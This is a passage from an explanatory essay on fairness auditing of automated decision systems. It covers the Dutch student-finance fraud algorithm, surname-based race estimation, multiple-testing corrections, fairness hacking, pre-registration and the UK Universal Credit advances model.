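But the first split might not separate those groups. Step 3 sorts people by how alike their records are and ignores how the tool treated them. If the records also include region, degree and previous industry, the software might sort applicants by those and spread people with career gaps evenly over both halves. The two halves would then have similar rejection rates, and the auditor would not notice that career gaps mattered. An auditor could instead train a decision tree to predict the tool's decisions from the records. The tree would choose its splits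 by outcome, but it would also be more likely to pick up differences due to chance.

A search for the worst-treated cluster will find one that looks bad even if the system is fair. Holstege and colleagues added two safeguards to the original method. First, they set aside 20% of the students for testing, clustered the other 80%, assigned each test student to the nearest cluster, and checked whether the clusters still differed among the test students. Second, they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with three clusters the threshold for each test is about 1.7%. In 1,000 simulations of a system that treated everyone alike, the clusters still differed substantially in the data used to form them, but not in fresh data.

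### What the search found

The 2014 search covered 214,599 students and produced three clusters:

| Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students living far from their parents |
| 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Students in higher professional education |
| 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational students living near their parents |

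Among the 42,920 held-back students, the shares rated high risk were again 3%, 19% and 49%, so the differences were not due to chance.

That test was easier to pass than it sounds, because the search used the same three features as the formula: education, age and distance. Apart from the small adjustment, any two students with the same three values got the same score, so the students held back for the test were almost certain to show the same pattern. The search only recovered part of a formula that anyone with the scoring table could read. It would be more useful for a complicated model, which has no such table.

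The link to migration background came from data outside the search. Statistics Netherlands had supplied the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance, and Holstege and colleagues averaged these shares over the combinations in each cluster. Everyone with the same combination was in the same cluster, so the estimates are probably close. But the researchers already knew from the earlier audit to look up migration background. An auditor without the official figures would have learned only that the formula disadvantaged vocational students who lived near their parents, and would have had to suspect a link to migration background without evidence from the search. The researchers call the tool a starting point for human experts.

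The worst-treated cluster also only roughly matches the group that the scandal was about. Going by the published percentages, it contained about 14,400 of the roughly 41,000 students in the search with a non-European background, or 35%. Most students in the cluster did not have such a background. If DUO had corrected only that cluster's scores, it would have done nothing for the other 65% of students with a non-European background.

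The 2019 results show how much can depend on missing data. Algorithm Audit's count of all 50,230 recipients that year found that the formula rated students with a non-European background high risk 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin. But the two clusters found by the 2019 search seemed to show the same disparity again. In one, the formula had rated 46% of students high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 17% and 14%.

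The two results cover different people. DUO often didn't know where the parents of refugees and other immigrants lived, and the formula gave students a score of zero when the distance was unknown. The search left out everyone with an unknown score, more than 11,000 students in 2019, but the official count included them. Students born in the Netherlands to non-European parents were still over-represented among the high-risk scores that year, so the formula's effect differed within the group the government apologised to.

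### Where judgement returns

Unsupervised search still involves a subjective choice of features, because the auditor has to choose which columns to search. In the Dutch case there were only three: education, age and distance. The ministry admitted that students with a "traditionally non-Dutch-sounding surname" were more likely to get a home visit, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*, but no search of those three columns could have produced a cluster defined by surnames. Adding every available column isn't a good solution either, because k-modes counts a match on each column equally, so 20 irrelevant columns can outweigh the one that matters.

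The choice of metric is just as important. Holstege and colleagues used the high-risk rating because DUO had checked the true living situation of only 3,179 students. Their search therefore could not detect the much larger gap that arose when staff chose whom to visit. To look for that gap, somebody would have had to suspect the staff's choices as well as the formula, and use a different metric.

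A search for gaps in high-risk ratings will also nearly always find one if it groups people by the formula's own inputs. A formula that scores people by education, for example, will give different scores to people with different educations. Holstege and colleagues demonstrated this by training a simple model on random labels unrelated to anyone's features. Its predictions still differed between clusters, and the ordinary test often reported bias. Their alternative test shuffles the labels many times and checks whether the real gap is larger than the gaps that appear by chance. Which test to use depends on what the auditor objects to. An auditor who thinks education should not affect suspicion of fraud at all will want to see every gap, including those that any model would produce.

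The minimum cluster size can also affect which group the search identifies as worst treated. In 2024, Algorithm Audit ran an earlier version of the search on the same 214,599 students with a minimum of 25,000 per cluster. The worst-treated cluster had 27,196 students, all in upper vocational education, and the formula had rated 53% of them high risk. The students in lower vocational education, who had the highest education factor and most often a non-European background, were in the other clusters. For the later version, the researchers tried minimums of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 and kept the one that separated the clusters best on a standard index. This time, students from both vocational levels were over-represented in the worst-treated cluster. The researchers had changed other details too, so the minimum may not fully explain the difference, but an auditor who had seen only the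 first run would have described the harmed group differently.

For an employer with 2,000 applicants, a search with a minimum cluster size of 100 could not find the group of 40 people whom the tool never selects. A minimum of 40 would allow it, but the search could then return up to 50 clusters. The selection rates in such small clusters would be unreliable, and correcting for multiple tests would make a real difference harder to confirm.

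Finally, someone has to decide whether the people in a cluster have a complaint, and on what grounds. Amnesty International argues that DUO discriminated against vocational students because of their socio-economic status, and that the government apologised only for the racial discrimination. Amnesty points out that vocational graduates in the Netherlands are worse off in income, health, life expectancy and political representation. If Amnesty is right, students in the worst-treated cluster had a discrimination claim regardless of where their parents were born.

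That argument is strong because Khaitan's theory of discrimination focuses on disadvantage in several parts of life, and the random checks had shown that education was a poor guide to misuse. A similar argument is much harder to make for people who live near their parents. They don't seem to be worse off in other ways, and a nearby address could conceivably be a sign that someone never moved out. The same cluster can be described by education, by distance or by the background that went with both, and an auditor can't use the software to determine which description matters.

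### Guessing the missing feature

An auditor who knows which feature is missing can try to infer it. In the United States, the usual method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines a person's surname with their address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula for the probability that someone belongs to a group:

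P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and the second is the share of the group that lives in the area. For example, half the people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and half to group B, and she lives in an area that is home to 1 in 10,000 members of group A and 4 in 10,000 of group B. The probability that she belongs to group B is 0.5 × 4 ÷ (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%.

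The formula for guessing a person's race from their surname and address assumes that the two are unrelated within a racial group. This is often untrue, since relatives tend to share a name and live near each other. American regulators have used the method anyway, most prominently in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans, because the law generally bars lenders from asking about race unless the loan is a mortgage. New York's rule on hiring audits forbids such guesses.

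Xin and colleagues checked the guesses against 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their race when they registered. They used a version of the method that also takes first names into account, and labelled each voter with the likeliest group. The percentages below follow from their counts:

| Group | Voters who reported it | Share of them labelled correctly | Share of people with the label who reported it |
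|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 86% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 74% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 67% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 20% |

The method got 81% of the labels right overall, but it labelled almost a third of Black voters as white, and it is nearly useless for people outside the four largest groups.

Mistakes like these usually make groups look more alike than they are. Xin and colleagues prove that the measured result for a labelled group is a weighted average of the true results of everyone who ends up in it:

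measured rate for a group = sum over all true groups of (share of the labelled people who come from that group × that group's true rate)

A hiring tool that selects 50% of white applicants and 36% of Black applicants would have an impact ratio of 0.72 and fail the four-fifths rule. If the race labels were as inaccurate as those for Black and white voters in North Carolina, 77% of the people labelled Black would be Black and 89% of those labelled white would be white. The measured selection rates would then be about 39% for people labelled Black and 48% for people labelled white, and the tool would pass with a ratio of 0.81.

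This calculation assumes that the tool treats wrongly labelled people like the rest of their true group. When it doesn't, guessing people's group can exaggerate a disparity. Xin and colleagues also assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode. Premiums were $2.66 a month higher for voters who said they were Black than for white voters. Mislabelling alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the comparison using guessed race gave $3.42. The method is more likely to label people Black if they live in areas with many Black residents, and area also affects the premium in these data. A white voter in such an area may therefore get both the wrong label and a higher premium. The premiums are averages rather than what anyone paid, so the dollar figures matter less than the finding that guessing race can either shrink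 or exaggerate a disparity.

After controlling for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment, the disparity for Black voters was still larger using guessed race ($2.27) than using reported race ($1.74).

Recent work has done more to protect people's privacy than to correct these errors. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the system LinkedIn uses to compare how its ranking software treats racial groups in the United States. Only about 6% of its American members have told the company their race. The researchers first tried to correct for the fact that these members had volunteered the information. They got the direction of the bias right but not its size.

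The system they settled on uses probabilities instead of assigning anyone a race. A member with an 80% probability of belonging to group B counts as 0.8 of a person in group B and a total of 0.2 across the other groups. One team holds these probabilities and another holds the ranking software's results. The teams exchange only encrypted data. The system decrypts only the totals, then deletes the individual estimates. Where members have stated their race, the system replaces some answers at random before using them, so that nobody can be sure what a particular person said.

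This addresses the serious objection that guessing might leave a company with a file of everyone's supposed race. It also avoids forcing an uncertain case into a single category. But the probabilities still depend on census tables of surnames and places, and Xin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that weighted averages of this kind, too, can overstate or understate a disparity.

In the Dutch case, the early inquiries based on surnames and neighbourhoods found bias in the same direction as the later official figures. The minister said the official figures gave the impression of an even stronger bias, although the two methods were not strictly comparable. We would expect this difference if wrong guesses had put some people in the wrong group. Linking an agency's records to a statistics office's data is better than guessing, because the auditor gets real group totals without seeing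 any individual's background, but private employers will rarely have this option.

### Protecting the worst-off group without naming it

Most training methods minimise a model's average error, so a model can do very badly for a few people if that makes it slightly better for everyone else. Another approach minimises the error for whoever is worst off. Holstege and colleagues connect this approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by how well its least advantaged members do. They cite versions by Hashimoto and others (2018) and Lahoti and others (2020).

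The simplest form needs only a minimum group size, such as 20% of people. During training, the software finds the 20% with the largest errors, adjusts the model to reduce their average error, and repeats. Suppose ten applicants have errors of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and seven times 0.1. The overall average is 0.27, but the worst two (20%) average 0.8. No group of two or more can average above 0.8, whatever its members have in common, so reducing that figure lowers the maximum average error for every such group, including those nobody has thought of.

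The weakness of this guarantee is that the worst 20% are just the people the model gets most wrong, who may not be a group in any ordinary sense. Some will be people whose manager typed in the wrong rating, and a model trained to fit mistaken records closely can get worse for everyone. Lahoti and others deal with this by training a second model to find patterns in the recorded features that predict large errors, and giving more weight to people who fit those patterns. This leaves out people whose large errors are due to chance, but it also leaves out any group that the recorded features can't reveal. Clustering has the same limit.

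Both versions measure error against the label, so neither protects people whose labels are unfair, such as women whose managers underrated their work. Models trained to limit the largest error also don't always meet the usual standards of parity between groups, as Holstege and colleagues note.

Someone also has to decide what "worst off" means. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares three definitions. The first looks at each group's error. The second looks at regret, the gap between a group's error and the lowest error that any model could achieve for it. The third, which the paper proposes, looks at how much of the possible improvement over a baseline each group has received. Imagine two groups that both start with an error of 50%. The best possible model for group A would bring its error down to 40%, and the best for group B would reach 10%. Three candidate models then compare like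 this:

| Model | Error, A and B | Largest error | Largest regret | Smallest share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41% and 40% | **41%** | 30 points | 25% |
| Second | 46% and 16% | 46% | **6 points** | 40% |
| Third | 44% and 24% | 44% | 14 points | **60%** |

Each model is the fairest by one definition. Minimising the largest error favours group A, whose cases are hard to predict, and leaves group B with an error four times what it could be. Regret and relative improvement adjust for how hard each group is to predict, but a developer can't calculate either without knowing who is in each group, and that information is missing here.

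This kind of training therefore can't replace an audit. It can limit how badly a model serves groups that nobody listed, but it doesn't measure selection rates or identify those groups. To find out whether the tool was harder on applicants with career gaps, the employer would still have to identify those applicants and compare their results with everyone else's.

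## Testing many features without false alarms or selective reporting

An auditor who tests enough features will eventually find a disparity by chance, even in a tool that has none. Suppose the invented tool treats everyone alike, and the auditor splits the 2,000 applicants into equal halves by something irrelevant, such as whether their birth date is odd or even. The halves' selection rates will rarely match exactly, and in about one such split in 20, they will differ by more than 4.3 percentage points by chance, which is enough to be statistically significant in the usual test. The test's significance level, normally 5%, is how often it gives a false alarm when there is no real difference.

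Every extra feature gives chance another opportunity. For k independent tests of features that make no difference:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95^k

That comes to 40% for ten tests and 64% for twenty. Related features, such as age and years of experience, tend to raise false alarms together, so the true figure is usually somewhat lower. But an auditor who combines features soon has far more than twenty tests, since five features with three categories each make 90 pairs of categories from different features.

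The four-fifths rule does not protect against false alarms, because it ignores chance. If a tool is fair to every group and selects 40% of people, it will select 16 people on average from a group of 40. But about 13% of the time it will select 12 or fewer, which puts the group's impact ratio below 0.8. Among ten separate groups of that size, the chance that at least one fails the rule is about 75%.

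### The Bonferroni correction and what it costs

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which the researchers in the Dutch audit used. An auditor testing 20 features divides the 5% threshold by 20 and calls a gap significant only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 0.25% of the time. The 20 chances of a false alarm add up to at most 5%, so the probability of one or more false alarms is also at most 5%, however the features are related.

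The price is statistical power, the probability that a test detects a disparity that really exists. To compare two groups of equal size, the auditor needs roughly:

people per group = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true selection rates. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level (1.96 for 5% and 3.02 for 0.25%), and z₂ depends on the power (0.84 for 80%). If the rates are 30% and 40%, a single test needs about 350 people per group. Correcting for twenty tests raises that to about 670. An auditor who makes the correction but has only 350 people per group will detect the gap about 41% of the time.

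Small groups suffer most. The table below gives the smallest gap that the invented audit would detect 80% of the time when it compares a group with all the other applicants:

| People in the group | One test | Corrected for 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 points | 8 points |
| 400 | 8 points | 11 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 19 points |
| 40 | 22 points | 30 points |

With the correction, the audit would probably report no significant difference even if the tool selected 20% of a group of 40 and 40% of everyone else. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a tool rejects 60% of all applicants, it will reject everyone in a group of five about 8% of the time by chance, so rejecting all five wouldn't be significant at the 5% level. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected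 a 15-point gap in about 9% of runs with five people in the group and about 95% of runs with 120.

The features with significant gaps are therefore not always the ones with the largest gaps. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) generated artificial patient records for 16 medical prediction tasks and compared error rates along 15 features. They ranked the features by how often each reached significance, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.56 with gap size. When they divided each gap by the smallest gap the test could detect for that feature, the correlation rose to 0.78. For true positive rates, the test's power to detect a gap depends on the number of true cases in the smaller group, which can be far smaller than the group itself.

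### Methods that lose less power

An auditor can tolerate some false alarms in exchange for missing fewer real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features. The auditor computes a p-value for each feature, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 features and a 5% limit, the threshold is 0.25% for the first p-value, 0.5% for the second, 0.75% for the third, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold and flags that feature and every feature before it.

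Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.7% and 3.6%, and the rest are above 10%. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first three features, while Bonferroni flags only the first.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use this procedure to flag groups that a model may be harming. They set a stricter standard for certifying that a model performs adequately for a group, because they consider a false certificate worse than a false flag. For certificates, they calculate bounds that hold for all the groups at once, using the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

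1. Draw people at random from the audit data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original.
2. Calculate every group's disparity in the new sample and how far it is from the original figure, with an adjustment for the group's size.
3. Record only the largest of these deviations.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that the largest deviation stays below 95% of the time.
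5. Use that value to set the margin of error for every group.

Resampling is less conservative than Bonferroni because many groups share members. If chance makes the rate for women too low, the rate for women over 50 will probably be too low as well. Bonferroni treats these as two separate risks of error, while resampling shows how often they occur together. Resampling can even cover an unlimited number of groups, such as every possible age range, if simple rules define them.

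The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In one simulation, Cherian and Candès allowed a 10% chance of any false certificate. The actual rate was 14.5% with 100 people, 17% with 400 and 9.5% with 1,600. An employer with a few hundred applicants should therefore treat the margins as approximate.

They also applied the flagging method to 6,781 defendants in the COMPAS data, looking for groups with a false positive rate at least five points above average. They tested roughly 50 groups defined by race, sex and age, with a false discovery rate of 10%. Earlier analyses had focused on race, but this one found that the disparity among African American defendants was concentrated among the younger ones, and it flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25.

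Very large audits have the opposite problem, because even trivial gaps become statistically significant. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance the auditor sets beforehand, rather than whether it differs from zero. They offer one test for formal findings, which limits false accusations. Their early-warning tests allow more false alarms near the tolerance in order to miss fewer violations. A regulator about to fine an employer has reason to use the formal test. An employer checking its own tool before launch should prefer an early-warning test, since a false alarm would lead only to some further investigation.

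### Choosing features to suit the result

All these methods assume that the auditor reports every test. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways of violating this assumption. In "intra-metric fairness hacking", someone keeps the fairness metric but adds or removes sensitive attributes until the result suits them. In "inter-metric fairness hacking", they keep the attributes and try different metrics. The names come from p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until they get a significant result.

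One simulation has 100 people, each with 1,000 yes-or-no attributes assigned at random, and an algorithm that is fair by design because it is right 75% of the time whatever a person's attributes. Yet error rates differ between people with and without a given attribute, and with so few people the gaps vary widely on both sides of zero. If an attribute divides the people into two groups of 50, chance alone produces a gap of more than 17 percentage points about one time in 20, which would be about 50 of the 1,000 attributes. Someone can therefore pick an attribute with a large gap to allege bias, or one with no gap to deny it.

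Meding and Hagendorff then trained a simple model on a US survey of medical expenditure to predict patients' use of health care. It was right 86.4% of the time on test data. They compared its results along all 134 yes-or-no attributes in the data and calculated intervals for race with and without a Bonferroni correction:

| Measure | Gap by race | Interval for one test | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
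|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | −12.1 points | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 points | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Rate of positive predictions | −8.4 points | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

All three gaps are significant if race is the only attribute tested. After the correction, only the gap in positive predictions still excludes zero. (The paper's text names the error rate as the measure that stays significant, but its intervals show otherwise.)

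The researchers present the correction as a safeguard, and it does stop people from passing off chance findings as bias. But they also point out that a company may want a non-significant result, and that the correction makes one easier to get. With the same model and patients, the gap in error rates by race would have stayed significant in an audit of 50 attributes but is not significant in the audit of 134.

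The same thing could happen in the invented audit. Suppose that 100 applicants used an old browser, and that the tool selected 30 of them and 770 of the other 1,900 (41%). The impact ratio is 0.74 and the p-value is about 3.6%, so the gap is significant if no other feature is tested. If the employer adds one more feature, such as month of birth, the threshold falls from 5% to 2.5% and the gap is no longer significant. An employer that wanted to hide a larger gap, such as the penalty for career gaps, could remove that feature from the audit.

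A correction for multiple tests is also harder to justify when each test answers a separate question. A woman's complaint about a tool doesn't become weaker because the auditor also compared users of different browsers. If the legal question is whether the tool disadvantages women, there is a good case for testing that at the ordinary 5% level and reporting it separately. The number of tests matters a great deal when the auditor wants to claim that the tool shows no disparity on any feature, or to pick out the worst of 20 results.

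People can also report selectively by choosing the metric that gives the result they want. For race, four of the 12 metrics that Meding and Hagendorff calculated pointed to bias against white people and eight to bias against black people, though these counts include gaps whether or not they were significant. This choice can tempt people who want to show bias as well as people who want to hide it. According to *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, auditors can "almost always find some metric" that suggests a problem.

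Auditors can report selectively without meaning to mislead anyone. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *(again) why I don’t like to talk so much about “p-hacking”* (2023), uses the term "forking paths" instead, because researchers may just be following the data in a way that seems reasonable. An auditor who sees an odd result for disability may sincerely decide that the records are unreliable and drop the feature, but might have kept the same records if the result had been reassuring. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes a similar risk for developers, who may train many models and keep the one with the best fairness score. Some of that score may be due to luck, in which case the model will do worse on new people.

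### Publishing the list before the test

The most direct remedy is to choose and publish the features, categories and metric before anyone calculates a result. Meding and Hagendorff recommend this, following pre-registration in science. The employer then cannot drop career gaps because the result is bad, or add month of birth to weaken a result for browsers. New York's law has a similar effect because it prescribes the categories.

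Pre-registering the list of features prevents selective reporting only if the people who write the list haven't seen the results. An employer that has already run the audit privately can register only the features on which it knows it will pass. An outside auditor can prevent some of this by registering the list before receiving the data, but the employer may still have influenced the list. Even an honest list can leave out a feature that matters, such as career gaps.

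Registered plans also change. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), which examines tests of language models rather than hiring tools, registered a plan on April 19 and amended it three days later. The researchers dropped one model and a planned check by human reviewers, and found two problems the plan hadn't anticipated. They listed these changes and labelled the later analyses exploratory, so readers can judge whether the changes matter. *CleanScore* (2026), another audit of language model tests, marks each analysis as registered or not, but its registration didn't specify a correction for multiple comparisons. A fairness auditor should register the correction too, because choosing it after seeing the results can determine which features are significant.

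Auditors should still be free to follow up unexpected findings. They can do so by separating confirmatory features, which they listed beforehand, from exploratory ones, which they noticed in the data. The correction for multiple testing counts only the confirmatory tests, so a long exploratory search doesn't reduce their power. An exploratory finding needs to be confirmed on different applicants, either some left out of the exploratory analysis, as in the Dutch audit, or next year's. Leaving applicants out reduces power in both parts of the audit, so it suits small groups poorly.

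The auditor should then publish every comparison, with the number of people, both rates and a confidence interval for the difference, so that readers who distrust the correction can apply a different one. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a company's audit of its own software, which decides whether to approve medical treatment in advance. The audit compared error rates by sex, age, race and socioeconomic status, with a tolerance of five percentage points set beforehand. The differences were no more than one point, and every interval lay within the tolerance. This result is much more informative than "no significant difference", which a tiny sample could also produce.

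Intervals also show which verdicts could easily have gone the other way. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits with small changes in how the computer did the arithmetic. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval included the threshold changed, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did.

### Running the audit in every reasonable way

Some choices, such as where to divide age into groups, have no single right answer. Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, deals with this by running the analysis for every combination of choices and reporting all the results. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) adapts the method to fairness, using US census data to predict which low-income people have public health insurance.

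They first varied nine decisions about building the model, such as which features to include and how to group ages, and trained 61,440 models. They scored each model by the larger of two gaps between racial groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates, so 0 means equal error rates and 1 is the worst possible score. The models' scores covered the whole range.

They then kept the models fixed and varied only the evaluation. An auditor could compare racial groups separately or merge all minorities into one group, keep or exclude certain groups, and use one of seven populations, such as the full data or only people in Los Angeles. These choices give 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate each model, and 1,720,320 scores in total. For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 in the standard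 evaluation and a perfect 0 in another.

This shows how easily someone could make an unfair model look fair, but it probably exaggerates how much honest auditors would disagree. Some of the options were bad, such as excluding groups, which the researchers "strongly discourage". When they kept racial groups separate, the score was the largest gap between any two groups, and the smallest group made up only 0.01% of the data. A group with a handful of members can have a true positive rate of 0% or 100% by chance, which pushes the score towards 1. The study also covers only one prediction task.

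Someone therefore has to decide which choices are reasonable enough to include. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) summarises later work in which people without technical training helped to narrow the options. Their input was particularly helpful in preventing the exclusion of whole groups. Simson and colleagues also warn against using a multiverse analysis to search for the most flattering score, which is a real danger if the employer runs the analysis and publishes only one result.

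A multiverse analysis suits different ways of measuring the same feature. The four age boundaries that gave ratios from 0.44 to 1.00 in the invented audit belong in one table. Averaging over different features makes less sense, because equal results for women and men and a penalty for career gaps can both be true.

### A list for the invented audit

The auditor of the hiring tool could publish the following plan before seeing any selections. It has ten confirmatory tests, so the corrected significance level is 0.5%. The last column gives the smallest gap that each test would detect 80% of the time.

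| Feature | Comparison | Tests | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women and men | 1 | 8 points |
| Race | Group A and group B | 1 | 8 points |
| Sex and race | Each of the four groups and everyone else | 4 | 9 points |
| Age | Under 40 and 40 or over | 1 | 8 points |
| Disability | 200 applicants who report one and everyone else | 1 | 13 points |
| Career gap | 400 applicants with a gap and everyone else | 1 | 10 points |
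| Browser | 100 applicants with an old browser and everyone else | 1 | 18 points |

In the plan, the auditor would also commit to publishing rates for the five age bands and all pairs of features as exploratory results, and would state that first language remains untested. The auditor would also report uncorrected intervals for sex, race and disability, because each is a separate legal question.

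The tests so far find no significant difference by sex or by race alone, but clear differences for the four combined groups and for career gaps. The age gap is also significant, although it passes the four-fifths rule. The browser gap is 10.5 points, well below the 18 points the audit could reliably detect, and its p-value of 3.6% is above the corrected threshold.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a result like the one for browsers as unresolved and looking at how the system makes its decisions. The auditor could check whether the application form passes the browser to the model, then submit the same application from two browsers and compare the scores.

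## Judging what a pass or a fail shows

After reporting every comparison, an auditor still has to explain which conclusions the figures support. An audit is valid to the degree that its evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so an audit with accurate figures can still have low validity. The comparison of women and men in the invented audit has no errors, but it is very weak evidence that two years at home won't count against a mother.

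### Validity in an audit

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) applies the social sciences' idea of validity to algorithms. It starts from constructs, their term for things that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. A researcher might measure status by income, but a retired couple with a small pension and a large house would then look poor. Fairness is also a construct, and an impact ratio by sex is one measure of it. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested" because people can understand one another and still disagree about what it consists of.

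A measure has content validity if it covers what people mean by the construct. An audit's content validity depends on whether the chosen features cover the concern that prompted it. If the employer ordered the audit because parents returning to work had complained, comparisons by sex and race don't cover the complaint, whatever the ratios are.

Jacobs and Wallach also ask whether a measure agrees with other reasonable measures of the same thing. The invented tool passes the four-fifths rule for age if the auditor draws the boundary at 40 (a ratio of 0.81) but fails if the boundary is 50 (0.64), so the pass at 40 can't support a claim that the tool has no problem with age.

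They count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity. Some measurement specialists would leave consequences out, since a thermometer is no less accurate when a doctor misreads it. But employers commission audits to act on them. If managers stop looking because the system passed on two features, the audit has made it less likely that anyone will notice the penalty for career gaps.

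### Three claims that people run together

After a pass, someone might say any of these:

1. We found no disparity on these features.
2. The system has no disparities.
3. The system is fair.

The invented audit supports the claim "we found no disparity" for sex alone and for race alone. But the confidence interval runs from about −4 to +4 percentage points, so the tool could still favour one sex by two points.

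The claim that this tool has no disparities is false. The tool selects applicants with a career gap less than half as often as others, and women in group B at 0.6 times the rate of women in group A. Either result alone refutes the claim, but no number of passes could prove it, because there is always another feature, combination or error rate to check.

A system that showed no disparity on any feature would not necessarily be fair. A tool that drew 800 names at random would show none, apart from chance, but the 1,200 people it rejected could still complain that nobody had considered their applications. A disparity doesn't prove that a system is unfair either, since selecting experienced people three times as often as inexperienced ones may be fair if the job requires skill.

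### The British benefits model

In Britain, people who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to live on until their first regular payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25, worth about £800 million. A machine learning model scores requests for fraud risk and refers the riskiest to an employee, who decides whether to pay.

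In its July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact on legitimate claimants". Of the nine characteristics in the Equality Act, DWP had measured only age, which it could work out from claimants' dates of birth.

For the others, DWP would have had to rely on an optional questionnaire. It analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have given an answer other than "prefer not to say", and too few of the claimants the model referred had done so. Such thresholds exist because people who don't answer may differ from those who do. Suppose the model refers 1,000 people, 600 state their ethnicity, and 240 of those belong to a minority. The minority share is 40% among those who answered, but among all 1,000 it could be anywhere from 24% to 64%, depending on how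 many of the other 400 belong to a minority.

That is a real problem, but a 70% threshold doesn't solve it. If 700 of 1,000 people had answered and 280 of them belonged to the minority, the true share could still be anywhere from 28% to 58%. DWP could have published the incomplete figures with the range of possible results, as Gerchick and colleagues did for the missing applicants in New York. Withholding the figures protects readers from a misleading number but leaves them unable to judge how bad the disparity could be.

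DWP added three features: whether the claim came from a couple, whether the claimant had reported an illness, and whether the claimant was a UK national. The law doesn't protect these features in the form DWP recorded them, and DWP warned readers not to treat any of them as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. A couple who claim together may be neither married nor in a civil partnership, and an illness may not meet the legal definition of a disability. Nationality appears in the Equality Act, but DWP does not count it as a protected characteristic in its own right.

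### What the relative likelihoods show

DWP compared each group with the largest group by relative likelihood, which works like an impact ratio. It calculated this once for how likely people were to be referred and once for how likely a referral was to be correct, meaning that the employee then refused the advance. It called a disparity "notable" if the ratio fell outside the range from 0.80 to 1.25, a two-sided version of the four-fifths rule.

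| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
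| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

All of these differ from 1 by more than chance would explain, except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals.

The figure of 49.24 needs care because people over 66 can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, such as through a younger partner, and make up 0.1% of the data. But because no group's referral rate can exceed 100%, the ratio implies that the model referred at most about 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44, and at most 5.7% from people aged 55 to 65. Over-referral is therefore a large disparity, but it affects a fairly small share of claimants, which helps DWP's case.

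DWP treats a result as good if both ratios are high or both are low. It reasons that a group with more referrals and more correct referrals probably has more fraudulent requests. It adds that this needn't mean the group's real members cheat more, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances. Claimants under 35 meet that standard, but those aged 45 and over don't, because the model refers them more often and is wrong about them more often. DWP admitted that, for this older group, the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect".

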